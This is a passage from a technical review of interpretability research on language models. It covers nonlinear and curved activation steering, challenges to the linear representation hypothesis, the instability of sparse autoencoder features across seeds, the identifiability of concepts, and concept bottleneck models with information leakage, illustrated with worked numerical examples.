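| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the straight line was 2.8 times as unnatural as the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. These states followed the curve more closely than the straight line did.

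Both methods start and end at the same two points, so they differ only at the settings in between. A user who wants Thursday instead of Monday can go all the way along the straight line without running into the problem. The curve matters when a user wants to stop at an intermediate value, such as raising a character's age from 36 to 60 on a path that leads to 91.

The approach also extends from curves to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model sequences of words generated by random walks on a 5 × 5 grid, from which the model learned the grid's layout. Steering on a fitted surface then changed either the vertical or the horizontal position without changing the other. In all these tasks, however, the answers are themselves values of the concept, and the researchers knew the correct order in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the approach on refusal,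 sycophancy or persuasion, where nobody knows the order or whether one exists.

### Seven separate states

A curve fitted through the seven weekdays always has points between the days, whether or not the model uses them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these in-between points mean anything. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the same kind of fitted ring, but at layer 2 instead of layer 28, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days.

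They then measured how strongly small changes to the layer-2 state affected layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low-sensitivity regions stretched inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research had found low sensitivity where hidden states normally occur, so the pattern suggests seven separate states.

There is little evidence that the gaps between days represent the time of day, with late Monday lying partway to Tuesday, though that would be a natural meaning for them. Engels and colleagues had reported such shifts. Gupta and colleagues also found them, but they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44 to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the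 model predicted, while steering along a separate direction outside the plane of the ring moved it by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either.

Uncertainty about the day mostly changed the position along a spoke, not between spokes. Each day therefore has its own direction, and the distance along it varies with how definite the day is. This fits the linear view better than the ring suggests. If the spokes were exact lines, the ring would even count as reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, because the days never occur together.

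Gupta and colleagues saw smoother transitions when they steered at layer 28. That layer is close to the output, where the path to the logits is nearly linear, so blending two states blends their logits. Some of the smoothness that Wurgaft and colleagues found may come from this near-linearity rather than from a continuous concept of the weekday. Ages and letters may behave differently from weekdays, since there is an age between 40 and 42 but no day between Monday and Tuesday.

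### Curved steering for behaviours

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied curved steering to behaviours with no known order. Their method expands each hidden state into a longer list that includes products of its numbers, such as the square of the first or the first times the second. Curves can become flat in the longer list. A circle, for example, satisfies x² + y² = 1, which is a linear equation in the squares. The method has four steps:

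1. Find the main directions of variation in the expanded space and compute the average position of each class of examples.
2. Move the current state along the straight line from one average towards the other.
3. Convert the result back to an approximate hidden state.
4. Add back the part of the original state that the main directions did not capture.

A straight line in the expanded space corresponds to a curve in the original one, so the size and direction of the edit depend on the starting state. Raval and colleagues compared this kind of edit with a difference-of-means vector on two small models. For the first four concepts, the table gives the largest rise in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer. For the last four, it gives the rise in a judge model's score, out of 100, for the trait in open-ended replies.

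| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
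| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The curved method won seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended text it won three, lost four and tied one. Raval and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is true only of the multiple-choice questions. On Phi, the linear vector barely changed the multiple-choice answers, so part of the curved method's advantage there may reflect a poor baseline. The trait scores don't measure fluency.

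Raval and colleagues offer evidence that the hidden states are curved. They trained generative models on the states and found that the shortest path between two states was often much longer than the straight line, by an amount that depended on the concept. However, their measure also lengthens paths through regions where the trained models disagree, so sparse data could account for some of the extra length. The result was clearer on artificial data with known curvature, where the two methods performed similarly when the curvature was low and linear steering failed badly when it was high.

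Another way to let the edit depend on the context is to drop the vector. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small additions to a model's attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, and used the same additions for every concept. On AxBench, the method beat prompting on all six models tested, scoring 1.55 to prompting's 1.32 on Llama-3.1-8B. For some concepts but not others, its average effect pointed in much the same direction as a difference-of-means vector. It is unclear how much of the gain came from abandoning linearity, because the additions have many more trainable numbers than a single vector and were trained on examples of good and bad replies.

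### One direction for four tasks

Rings and curves are compatible with much of the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) is a stronger challenge because its experiments, which use common language models and common steering goals, contradict both parts of the hypothesis.

In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength steered the model for a different one of four tasks and not for the other three. If a vector's length represented intensity, a greater strength would have produced more of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered well for a different task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. If concepts combined by addition, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

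Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a vector step by step to make the desired responses more likely. The training objective also included a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Such a penalty is usually meant to keep a steered model's predictions close to the original ones. One of the four tasks was negative sentiment, graded by a judge model, on prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

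A few ordinary neurons could produce both results. Suppose steering moves the state a distance s along v, and three neurons in a later layer output s − 1, s − 2 and s − 3, with negative values set to zero. The first output minus twice the second plus the third equals 1 when s is 2, and 0 whenever s is below 1 or above 3. If that combination drives one task, three more neurons with thresholds at 3, 4 and 5 can drive another task at s = 4 without affecting the first.

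For the addition experiment, let a and b be the distances moved along two vectors. Suppose that one task depends on the amount by which a exceeds b, another on the amount by which b exceeds a, and a third on the amount by which a + b exceeds 1:

| Vectors added | a | b | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
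| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Whether optimised vectors count

Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them with an optimiser. A space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions, so the search may find one with four unrelated effects even if the model never uses that direction when it processes ordinary text. On this view, the experiments show what the later layers can be made to do but give little evidence about how the model represents concepts.

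Hewitt anticipated the objection and rejects the idea that difference-of-means vectors, or those from sparse autoencoders, are more natural than vectors learned by gradient descent. Hewitt calls averages of hidden states "odd, unnatural objects" in a space with so many dimensions. The learned vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text, so excluding them from a theory of steering would be strange. Shukla did not find the target concept's features inside steering vectors from four standard methods, which supports part of this reply. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" formally, and accepts that a suitable definition may exist.

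One possible definition of "natural" comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who treat a hidden state as natural if similar states often occur when the model runs without steering. This definition applies to the steered state rather than the vector, so the same vector can produce a natural state at one strength and an unnatural state at another. By this definition, Hewitt's first experiment would count fully against the hypothesis only if the states at all four strengths resembled ones that the model often reaches without steering.

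Hewitt cites a case in which networks learned something similar without anyone searching for it. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat sequences. The networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. Because the networks were small and the task was artificial, this result shows only that ordinary training can produce such a representation.

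The experiments also show that a direction can have more than one meaning, but they leave open much of the hypothesis, which is that a concept has a direction. Sarcasm could have a direction that keeps its meaning at different steering strengths, even though other directions do not. Hewitt agrees that some directions may be linear but objects to relying on this without testing it. Wurgaft and colleagues mention earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in which a concept's log-probability rose linearly with steering strength when the representation was linear. A direction can therefore be reliable over a range of strengths, but a test at strength 1 does not establish its effect at strength 3, nor do separate tests of two vectors establish the effect of their sum.

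### Several concepts at once

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found that steering for one personality trait still changed others even when the trait directions were forced to be exactly perpendicular. This constraint also sometimes made the steering weaker. The conflicting results on combining steering vectors had suggested that perpendicular directions might solve much of this problem.

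*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), a study of whether interpretability methods can separate known concepts, reports that steering one learned feature often affected many concepts even in idealised settings, although the features hardly interacted with each other. Showing that two features occupy separate spaces was therefore not enough to show that each controlled only one concept.

Suppose the vocabulary in the two-dimensional recipe example has a third token, "oil", with output row (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet adding either one raises the logit of "oil" by 1. The two edits are perpendicular at the layer where they are added, but their side effects depend on how the rest of the network processes them.

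Even perpendicular edits lengthen the hidden state. Suppose a state of length 10 receives five vectors of length 5, all perpendicular to the state and to each other. Its new length is √(100 + 5 × 25) = 15. After the final rescaling, the original content counts for only two-thirds as much as before. Some methods avoid this by rotating the state towards the concept without changing its length. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes rotation combined with a few additional techniques as better than linear steering on several benchmarks. In Xenos and colleagues' comparison on AxBench, however, the rotation method scored only about half as well as difference of means.

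Nonlinear methods can do better with several concepts. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained one nonlinear classifier to recognise all the target behaviours from the hidden state. At each step, they moved the state in the direction that most increased the classifier's scores for the behaviours they wanted. The direction therefore depended on the current state and the combination of behaviours. This method outperformed strong baselines across three model families.

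Controlling two concepts at once can be difficult even without steering vectors. Fritz (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested control through prompting and found that performance often dropped when a prompt asked for two concepts instead of one, even for pairs that should be separable, such as humour and persuasiveness. A steering method that loses some control when it combines two concepts should therefore be compared with prompting for the same pair, as well as with steering for each concept alone.

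### What it costs to give up linearity

If directions are too simple to describe how a network represents concepts, researchers can allow more flexible descriptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this flexibility has a drawback. They studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher proposes a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. The algorithm passes if changing a variable through the map changes the network's output in the same way as it changes the algorithm's output.

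Researchers usually require the map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Roughly, if every input produces a distinct hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from that state and itself assign whatever value the algorithm requires. Billa's nonlinear probe, which outscored the model on geography, may have been a small example of this.

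Researchers who use a strictly linear map can miss concepts that the network uses, but if they put no restrictions on the map, they can find concepts that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a map between these extremes. The same problem applies to curved steering methods, because they also rely on a map, from the setting a user chooses to a hidden state.

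Wurgaft and colleagues reply that fitting curves to naturally occurring states provides the missing restriction. This rules out many arbitrary maps, but in the weekday experiment it constrains the curve at only seven points. A smooth curve can pass through seven points in any order, and the researchers supplied the order. The match between distances along the curve and distances between outputs is better evidence, because the fit did not guarantee it. A stricter test would be to leave some ages out of the fit and check whether the curve passes close to them.

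### Curves, subspaces and bounded ranges

Sutter and colleagues' result concerns maps that a researcher can adapt to a finished network. Building control points into a model has an advantage if the architecture fixes the map before training, because nobody can adjust the map afterwards to make a concept appear. But the network may still fail to use the control point as intended.

The form of the control point should therefore depend on the concept. A cyclic quantity such as the time of day needs at least two dimensions, with the angle as the setting, because a single number would put 23:59 and 00:00 at opposite ends of the scale. An ordered quantity such as age may need a curve. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues' results support a seven-position selector rather than a continuous dial, because the settings between two days have no clear meaning.

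Concepts that run from less to more still need limits on steering strength. A control point for sarcasm could be a single direction with a stated range of strengths. The designer would check that, within this range, more strength gives more sarcasm and changes little else, and the software could reject values outside it. A linear connection from the concept to the logits would remove the thresholds that could make a direction change its meaning, but most control points act through further nonlinear layers.

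Combinations of concepts are harder to cover. A model with 100 named concepts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, each of which could in principle behave like the sum in Hewitt's second experiment. Nobody can test them all at several strengths, so a designer would have to use the architecture to limit how concepts interact, or train on random combinations and test a sample of those left out of training.

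## What a built-in control point has to guarantee

Several different directions, features or internal descriptions can fit the same trained model equally well, and ordinary training does not single out any of them. Better examples and better estimators can improve a direction found in a trained model, but they do not remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity is the main argument for deciding in advance where a concept should sit in a model. It is also why a designer has to state what a control point must do before anyone relies on its name.

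### Different vectors with the same effect

In the recipe model with three numbers in its hidden state, the third number had no direct effect on "olive" or "butter". If no later layer uses it either, the vectors (3, −1, 0) and (3, −1, 7) steer identically, so testing the output cannot show which one is the Mediterranean direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalised this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A small edit v to the hidden state changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. If J maps some nonzero vector to zero, adding a multiple of that vector to v doesn't change Jv, so infinitely many small edits have approximately the same effect on the logits.

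Their experiments support the argument less well than the mathematics does. They steered five traits, such as formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. In another test, two methods of estimating a direction gave vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. But these tests compare two steered outputs, so two vectors that barely steered would also pass. J also varies between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

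Having many equally good vectors is harmless when the goal is only to change the output, but it matters when the goal is to monitor the concept or to say where the model represents it. Probes don't reliably show where that is, because they can detect information that the model never uses. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes reached high accuracy even on randomised embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

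A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests whether these directions are the model's own units by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by reading vectors and matching by writing vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

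Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more autoencoders helped only slowly. With nine, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so someone looking for that control point would have found it with one seed and missed it with another.

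Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked whether each feature had a close match in each of the other autoencoders. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the writing vectors and studied a different model and layer.

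The rule that keeps the features sparse made a large difference. In this table, explained variance is the share of the variation in hidden states that the autoencoder reproduces:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
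| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features lie in a region of the hidden-state space that is much the same for every seed, although each autoencoder divides it up differently, so these features are not just noise. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so each run can end up with a different pair. Something similar could happen with concepts arranged in a ring, such as the weekdays.

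More data helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B's hidden states. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the large run's, but only 2% of features matched under a strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper also proves that more data makes the features converge, but only under several assumptions. One is that the training objective has a single best set of features, which more data cannot ensure.

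Despite this instability, common, influential features can be fairly reproducible without any change to the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those activate. They also pooled features from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built a new autoencoder that reproduced the hidden states almost as well as a standard one. These results don't guarantee that the feature for a particular concept will be reproducible.

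### What training data can and cannot determine

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Concepts learned from unlabelled data generally are not identifiable. Suppose texts vary in two independent ways, the amount of Mediterranean cooking m and the formality f, and that each follows a bell curve with the same spread. Now define two other quantities:

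a = (m + f) / √2  and  b = (m − f) / √2

The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A process that starts from a and b, converts them back to m (Mediterranean cooking) and f (formality), and then writes a text will produce exactly the same texts as one that starts from m and f. Nobody can tell from unlabelled texts which pair is right, even though raising a by 1 raises both Mediterranean cooking and formality by 0.71.

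In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this problem extends beyond bell curves. For any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many completely mixed alternatives fit the data equally well. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. Without labels, they could not identify the well-separated models. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the method. The theorem does not rule out success when a method's built-in assumptions match the data. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at a time.

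Next-token prediction determines more than this, because it also fixes the probability a model assigns to every token. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) considers two models that give identical probabilities for every text. If the hidden states and output rows vary in enough directions, one model's final hidden states are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Many linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can read the answer to a question, therefore hold in both models or in neither.

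The angles between concept directions can change without affecting a model's predictions. Suppose the two-number recipe model has state (1, 2) and output rows (1, 0) for "olive" and (0, 1) for "butter". If we replace every state (x, y) with (x + y, y) and change the rows to (1, −1) and (0, 1), the state becomes (3, 2) and the logits are still 1 and 2. But the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Predicting text well therefore doesn't depend on keeping concepts perpendicular, so a designer who wants them perpendicular has to impose that constraint.

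The result covers only the final hidden state and requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar hidden states. They constructed two models that put almost all their probability on the same answer but arrange the answers differently in space. As the models become more confident, the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero while their hidden states stay just as different. They also found dissimilar hidden states in image classifiers with similar accuracy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could match the same network and that one algorithm could match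 several parts of it.

### What labels and matched pairs add

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, connect this theory to named concepts. They assume that hidden concepts generate the text, that the text almost completely reveals them, and that different next tokens imply only slightly different concepts. Under these conditions, the final hidden state is approximately a linear mixture of the concepts' log-probabilities:

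h ≈ A · (log-probability of each value of each concept, given the text) + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If a recipe is 90% likely to be Mediterranean, the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" are −0.11 and −2.30. At 99% they are −0.01 and −4.61, and at 99.9% they are −0.001 and −6.91. Each step moves the state by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. In this account, distance along a concept's direction represents how certain it is that the text has the concept, not how strongly the text has it.

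Recovering the log-probabilities requires undoing the mixture A, and many solutions fit equally well. Liu and colleagues narrow them down by assuming that few concepts are present at once. They apply this assumption to the probabilities, whereas a sparse autoencoder applies it to the feature values. Both choices are plausible, but they lead to different features.

To check the result, Liu and colleagues used 27 counterfactual pairs, texts that differ in only one concept. They trained a linear classifier to detect each difference and compared its output with the features found without labels. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

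Counterfactual pairs are useful because ordinary labels can leave the same ambiguity as unlabelled data. If every text labelled Mediterranean is also formal, the labels fit a as well as they fit m. A pair of recipes with the same formality but different cuisines separates the two. Such pairs are hard to write, and they show only how the hidden state responds to the concept. To find out whether the model uses that part of the hidden state, researchers have to edit it and observe the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that even then the output alone cannot single out one direction, and they conclude that researchers also need constraints on the model's structure.

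### Five conditions for a control point

Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions that such a structure should meet. The first three concern cause and effect, and require the control point to do what the explanation predicts. The last two concern meaning, and require its name to be accurate and the named concepts to account for enough of the output. The table gives a test for each condition and a case that fails only that one. The "sports" example is theirs.

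| Condition | Test | A case that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Does the model compute its output from this variable? | A separate network scores each recipe for Mediterranean cooking and correctly predicts how masking words will change the logits. The main model never uses the score. |
| Agreement | Does an edit change the logit by the predicted amount? | A concept value m adds 4m² to the logit of "olive". At m = 0.5 the slope is 4, so the explanation predicts that raising m to 1 will add 2. It adds 3. |
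| Validity | Did training cover states like the edited one? | A concept value stays between 0 and 1 in training, and a user sets it to 10. The logit rises exactly as predicted, but the edited state is off-distribution. |
| Interpretation | Does the description cover what the variable encodes? | A variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. |
| Coverage | Do named concepts supply at least the required share of the prediction? | Named concepts supply 5% of each logit, and a residual channel, which carries everything else, supplies 95%. |

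The conditions overlap somewhat. The nativeness example works only because the user edits the input words. If the user edited the separate network's score directly, nothing would happen, and any prediction of a change would also fail the agreement condition.

Each condition corresponds to a choice in training. Labelled concepts provide the intended meanings. Routing the prediction through a layer of concepts that add up to the logits provides nativeness and makes agreement exact. Further terms in the training objective keep the variables close to their labels and limit the residual channel. Training on texts with masked words prepares the model for input edits that remove words, but not for edits to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues keep concept edits within the range of values seen in training.

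Checking the range of each concept separately can miss gaps in their combinations. The texts given to a model may cover every level of sarcasm and every level of formality but include none high in both. The definition also lets the designer choose the permitted error in agreement and the required coverage, so a claim that a model meets the five conditions is hard to evaluate without both numbers.

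### Is it enough to be on the path?

Other definitions are weaker. In their ACL conference survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the critical path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. They call this causal necessity. They also count models with side channels as intrinsic, though they say these models give up some structural faithfulness for better performance.

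This criterion requires little more than nativeness. A model whose named concepts supply 5% of each logit satisfies it, because changing them still changes the output. So does a model whose "sports" variable also encodes gender. Taken literally, the criterion would even admit many found directions, since adding a steering vector to a hidden state also changes the output. In the survey, these directions differ from built-in controls in that the designers did not build them into the model. The criterion is reasonable for sorting research papers, but meeting it is little evidence that a control will behave as its label suggests.

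*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a person if they can translate its inputs into their own terms, reason from there, and reach the same answer as they would by running the model and translating its output. Checking this for every combination of ten yes-or-no concepts takes 1,024 cases, while 100 black-and-white pixels would take about 10³⁰. A small set of named concepts therefore makes the check feasible, provided that the model's answer depends on nothing else. A residual channel lets other information affect the answer, so the user's predictions may be wrong even when every named value is right.

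### Should concepts be designed?

In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) argues that the field should treat concepts as a design decision, like the choice of tokenizer, and stop relying on finding them after training. Shani uses the seed studies as evidence that much of the structure found in a model is specific to one training run. Designers could add concepts to the training objective, the architecture or text generation, and take them from the model's own representations or from human sources such as knowledge graphs.

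Human concepts combine systematically, so a person who knows "sarcastic" and "recipe" can imagine a sarcastic recipe without having read one. Shani cautions that giving a model a variable for each concept does not ensure that it combines them by a reusable rule instead of by associations learned from examples. The sum of Hewitt's two vectors steered for a third task, which shows that explicit units can combine badly.

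The concepts can come from people or from the model. Human categories are easier to understand, but fixing them too early may prevent the model from learning distinctions it would otherwise have learned. A single variable for Mediterranean cooking, for instance, could blur the difference between Greek and Moroccan food. Categories drawn from the model avoid this problem, but users may not recognise them. No shared benchmark exists for comparing these options. Shani also says that designing a concept does not settle what it means for a model to represent one. Shani suggests extending tests of stability across seeds to concept layers and other built-in designs.

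### A fixed name and an unfixed use

Madsen and colleagues point out that models with equal accuracy can have contradictory explanations. To address this, they fix the list of concepts and how the concepts add up to the logits, so every training run has the same interface. This removes some of the ambiguity, because the variable for Mediterranean cooking is in a known place, labels determine its intended values, and nobody has to choose among thousands of features that vary with the seed.

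However, the rest of the network can still vary. Two runs with the same interface could divide the work differently between the named variable and the residual channel, and the same edit could then have different effects. The five conditions limit how much of the prediction the residual channel may supply, but not what it may contain.

Suppose the logit of "olive" is 3m + r, where m is the named value for Mediterranean cooking and r comes from the residual channel. Both m and r are 1 in Mediterranean texts and 0 in other texts, and the logit of "butter" is always 2.

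| Text | m | r | Logit of "olive" | Probability of "olive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean | 1 | 1 | 4 | 88% |
| Mediterranean, with m set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |

The model computes its output from m, so it meets the condition of nativeness. Setting m to 0, which is within the range seen in training, lowers the logit for "olive" by 3, exactly as predicted. The label is accurate, and m supplies three-quarters of the logit in Mediterranean texts, so the model meets all five conditions if the required coverage is 70%. Yet setting m to 0 still leaves "olive" more than twice as likely as in a text about other cooking, because r carries the same concept.

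Madsen and colleagues add a training term that encourages the two channels to carry different information, but their definition does not require the channels to do so. Training a probe for Mediterranean cooking on the residual channel would reveal overlap that comparing predicted and observed logits would not. Asking readers whether the text still seems Mediterranean after the variable is set to zero would also reveal it.

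## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks past them

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a model that holds values for a fixed set of named concepts. One network, the concept predictor, computes these values from the input, and another, the label predictor, computes the output from them alone. A person can read the values, correct one that looks wrong, and rerun only the label predictor.

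Suppose a model judges whether a recipe is Mediterranean from three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The linear label predictor multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1. One recipe asks for "EVOO", short for extra virgin olive oil, but the concept predictor misses the abbreviation. A cook notices the mistake and sets "olive oil" to 1.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Corrected value | Contribution |
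|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Chickpeas | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Butter | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Total score | | | −0.2 | | 2.5 |
| Probability of "Mediterranean" | | | 45% | | 92% |

The correction raises the value by 0.9 and the weight is 3, so the score rises by exactly 2.7, which the cook could have calculated without running the model.

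### X-rays and birds

Earlier systems that used the same idea were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that modern networks could close most of the gap. Its models predicted the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays through 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and the species of a bird from a photograph through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The method needs concept labels for training but not afterwards, and both datasets included them.

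They compared three ways of training the two networks:

- **Independent:** the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and never sees the concept predictor's output until testing.
- **Sequential:** the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its predicted values.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ gives priority to the label.

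| Training | Error in x-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Bird species misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The x-ray error is a root mean square, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays, but it increased error on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to the model without concept training. On birds, the average concept error was about 3% for the bottlenecks and 9% for the probes.

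Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted values with the true ones from the dataset. On x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes, where one group might be all the wing colours. Those results are optimistic, because the dataset treats all birds of a species as having the same attributes and the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

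The training method affected how well corrections worked. With all ten x-ray concepts corrected, independent training gave the lowest error because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two methods. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts, because its concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

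### What a soft value can carry

A soft value is one that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, usually the predicted probability that a concept is present. Its exact size can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept's name, which is called leakage. An example is the "sports" variable from Madsen and colleagues, which also encodes gender. Suppose a model that summarises news gives "sports" a value of 0.95 for men's matches and 0.85 for women's. Both values correctly indicate sport. But the rest of the model can use the difference to choose a pronoun, for instance by computing

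logit of "he" − logit of "she" = 40 × (value of "sports" − 0.9)

For a women's match this gives a difference of −2, so "he" has a 12% chance against "she". An editor who knows that the article is about sport corrects the value from 0.85 to 1. The difference becomes 4, and the chance of "he" rises to 98%. The correction was accurate, but it also changed the predicted gender of the players.

Joint training rewards this kind of encoding. If the concept error is the negative logarithm of the value, lowering "sports" from 0.95 to 0.85 increases the concept error by 0.11. Choosing the right pronoun with 88% confidence instead of 50% reduces the output error by 0.57, so the encoding lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 5. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same process with two values, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have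 both, but the concept predictor can make "fur" slightly higher for cats and "tail" slightly higher for dogs, and the label predictor can compare them.

Leakage also occurs when nothing in the concept predictor's training rewards encoding the output. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset that contained no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two soft values. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been 50% accurate, but it reached 69%.

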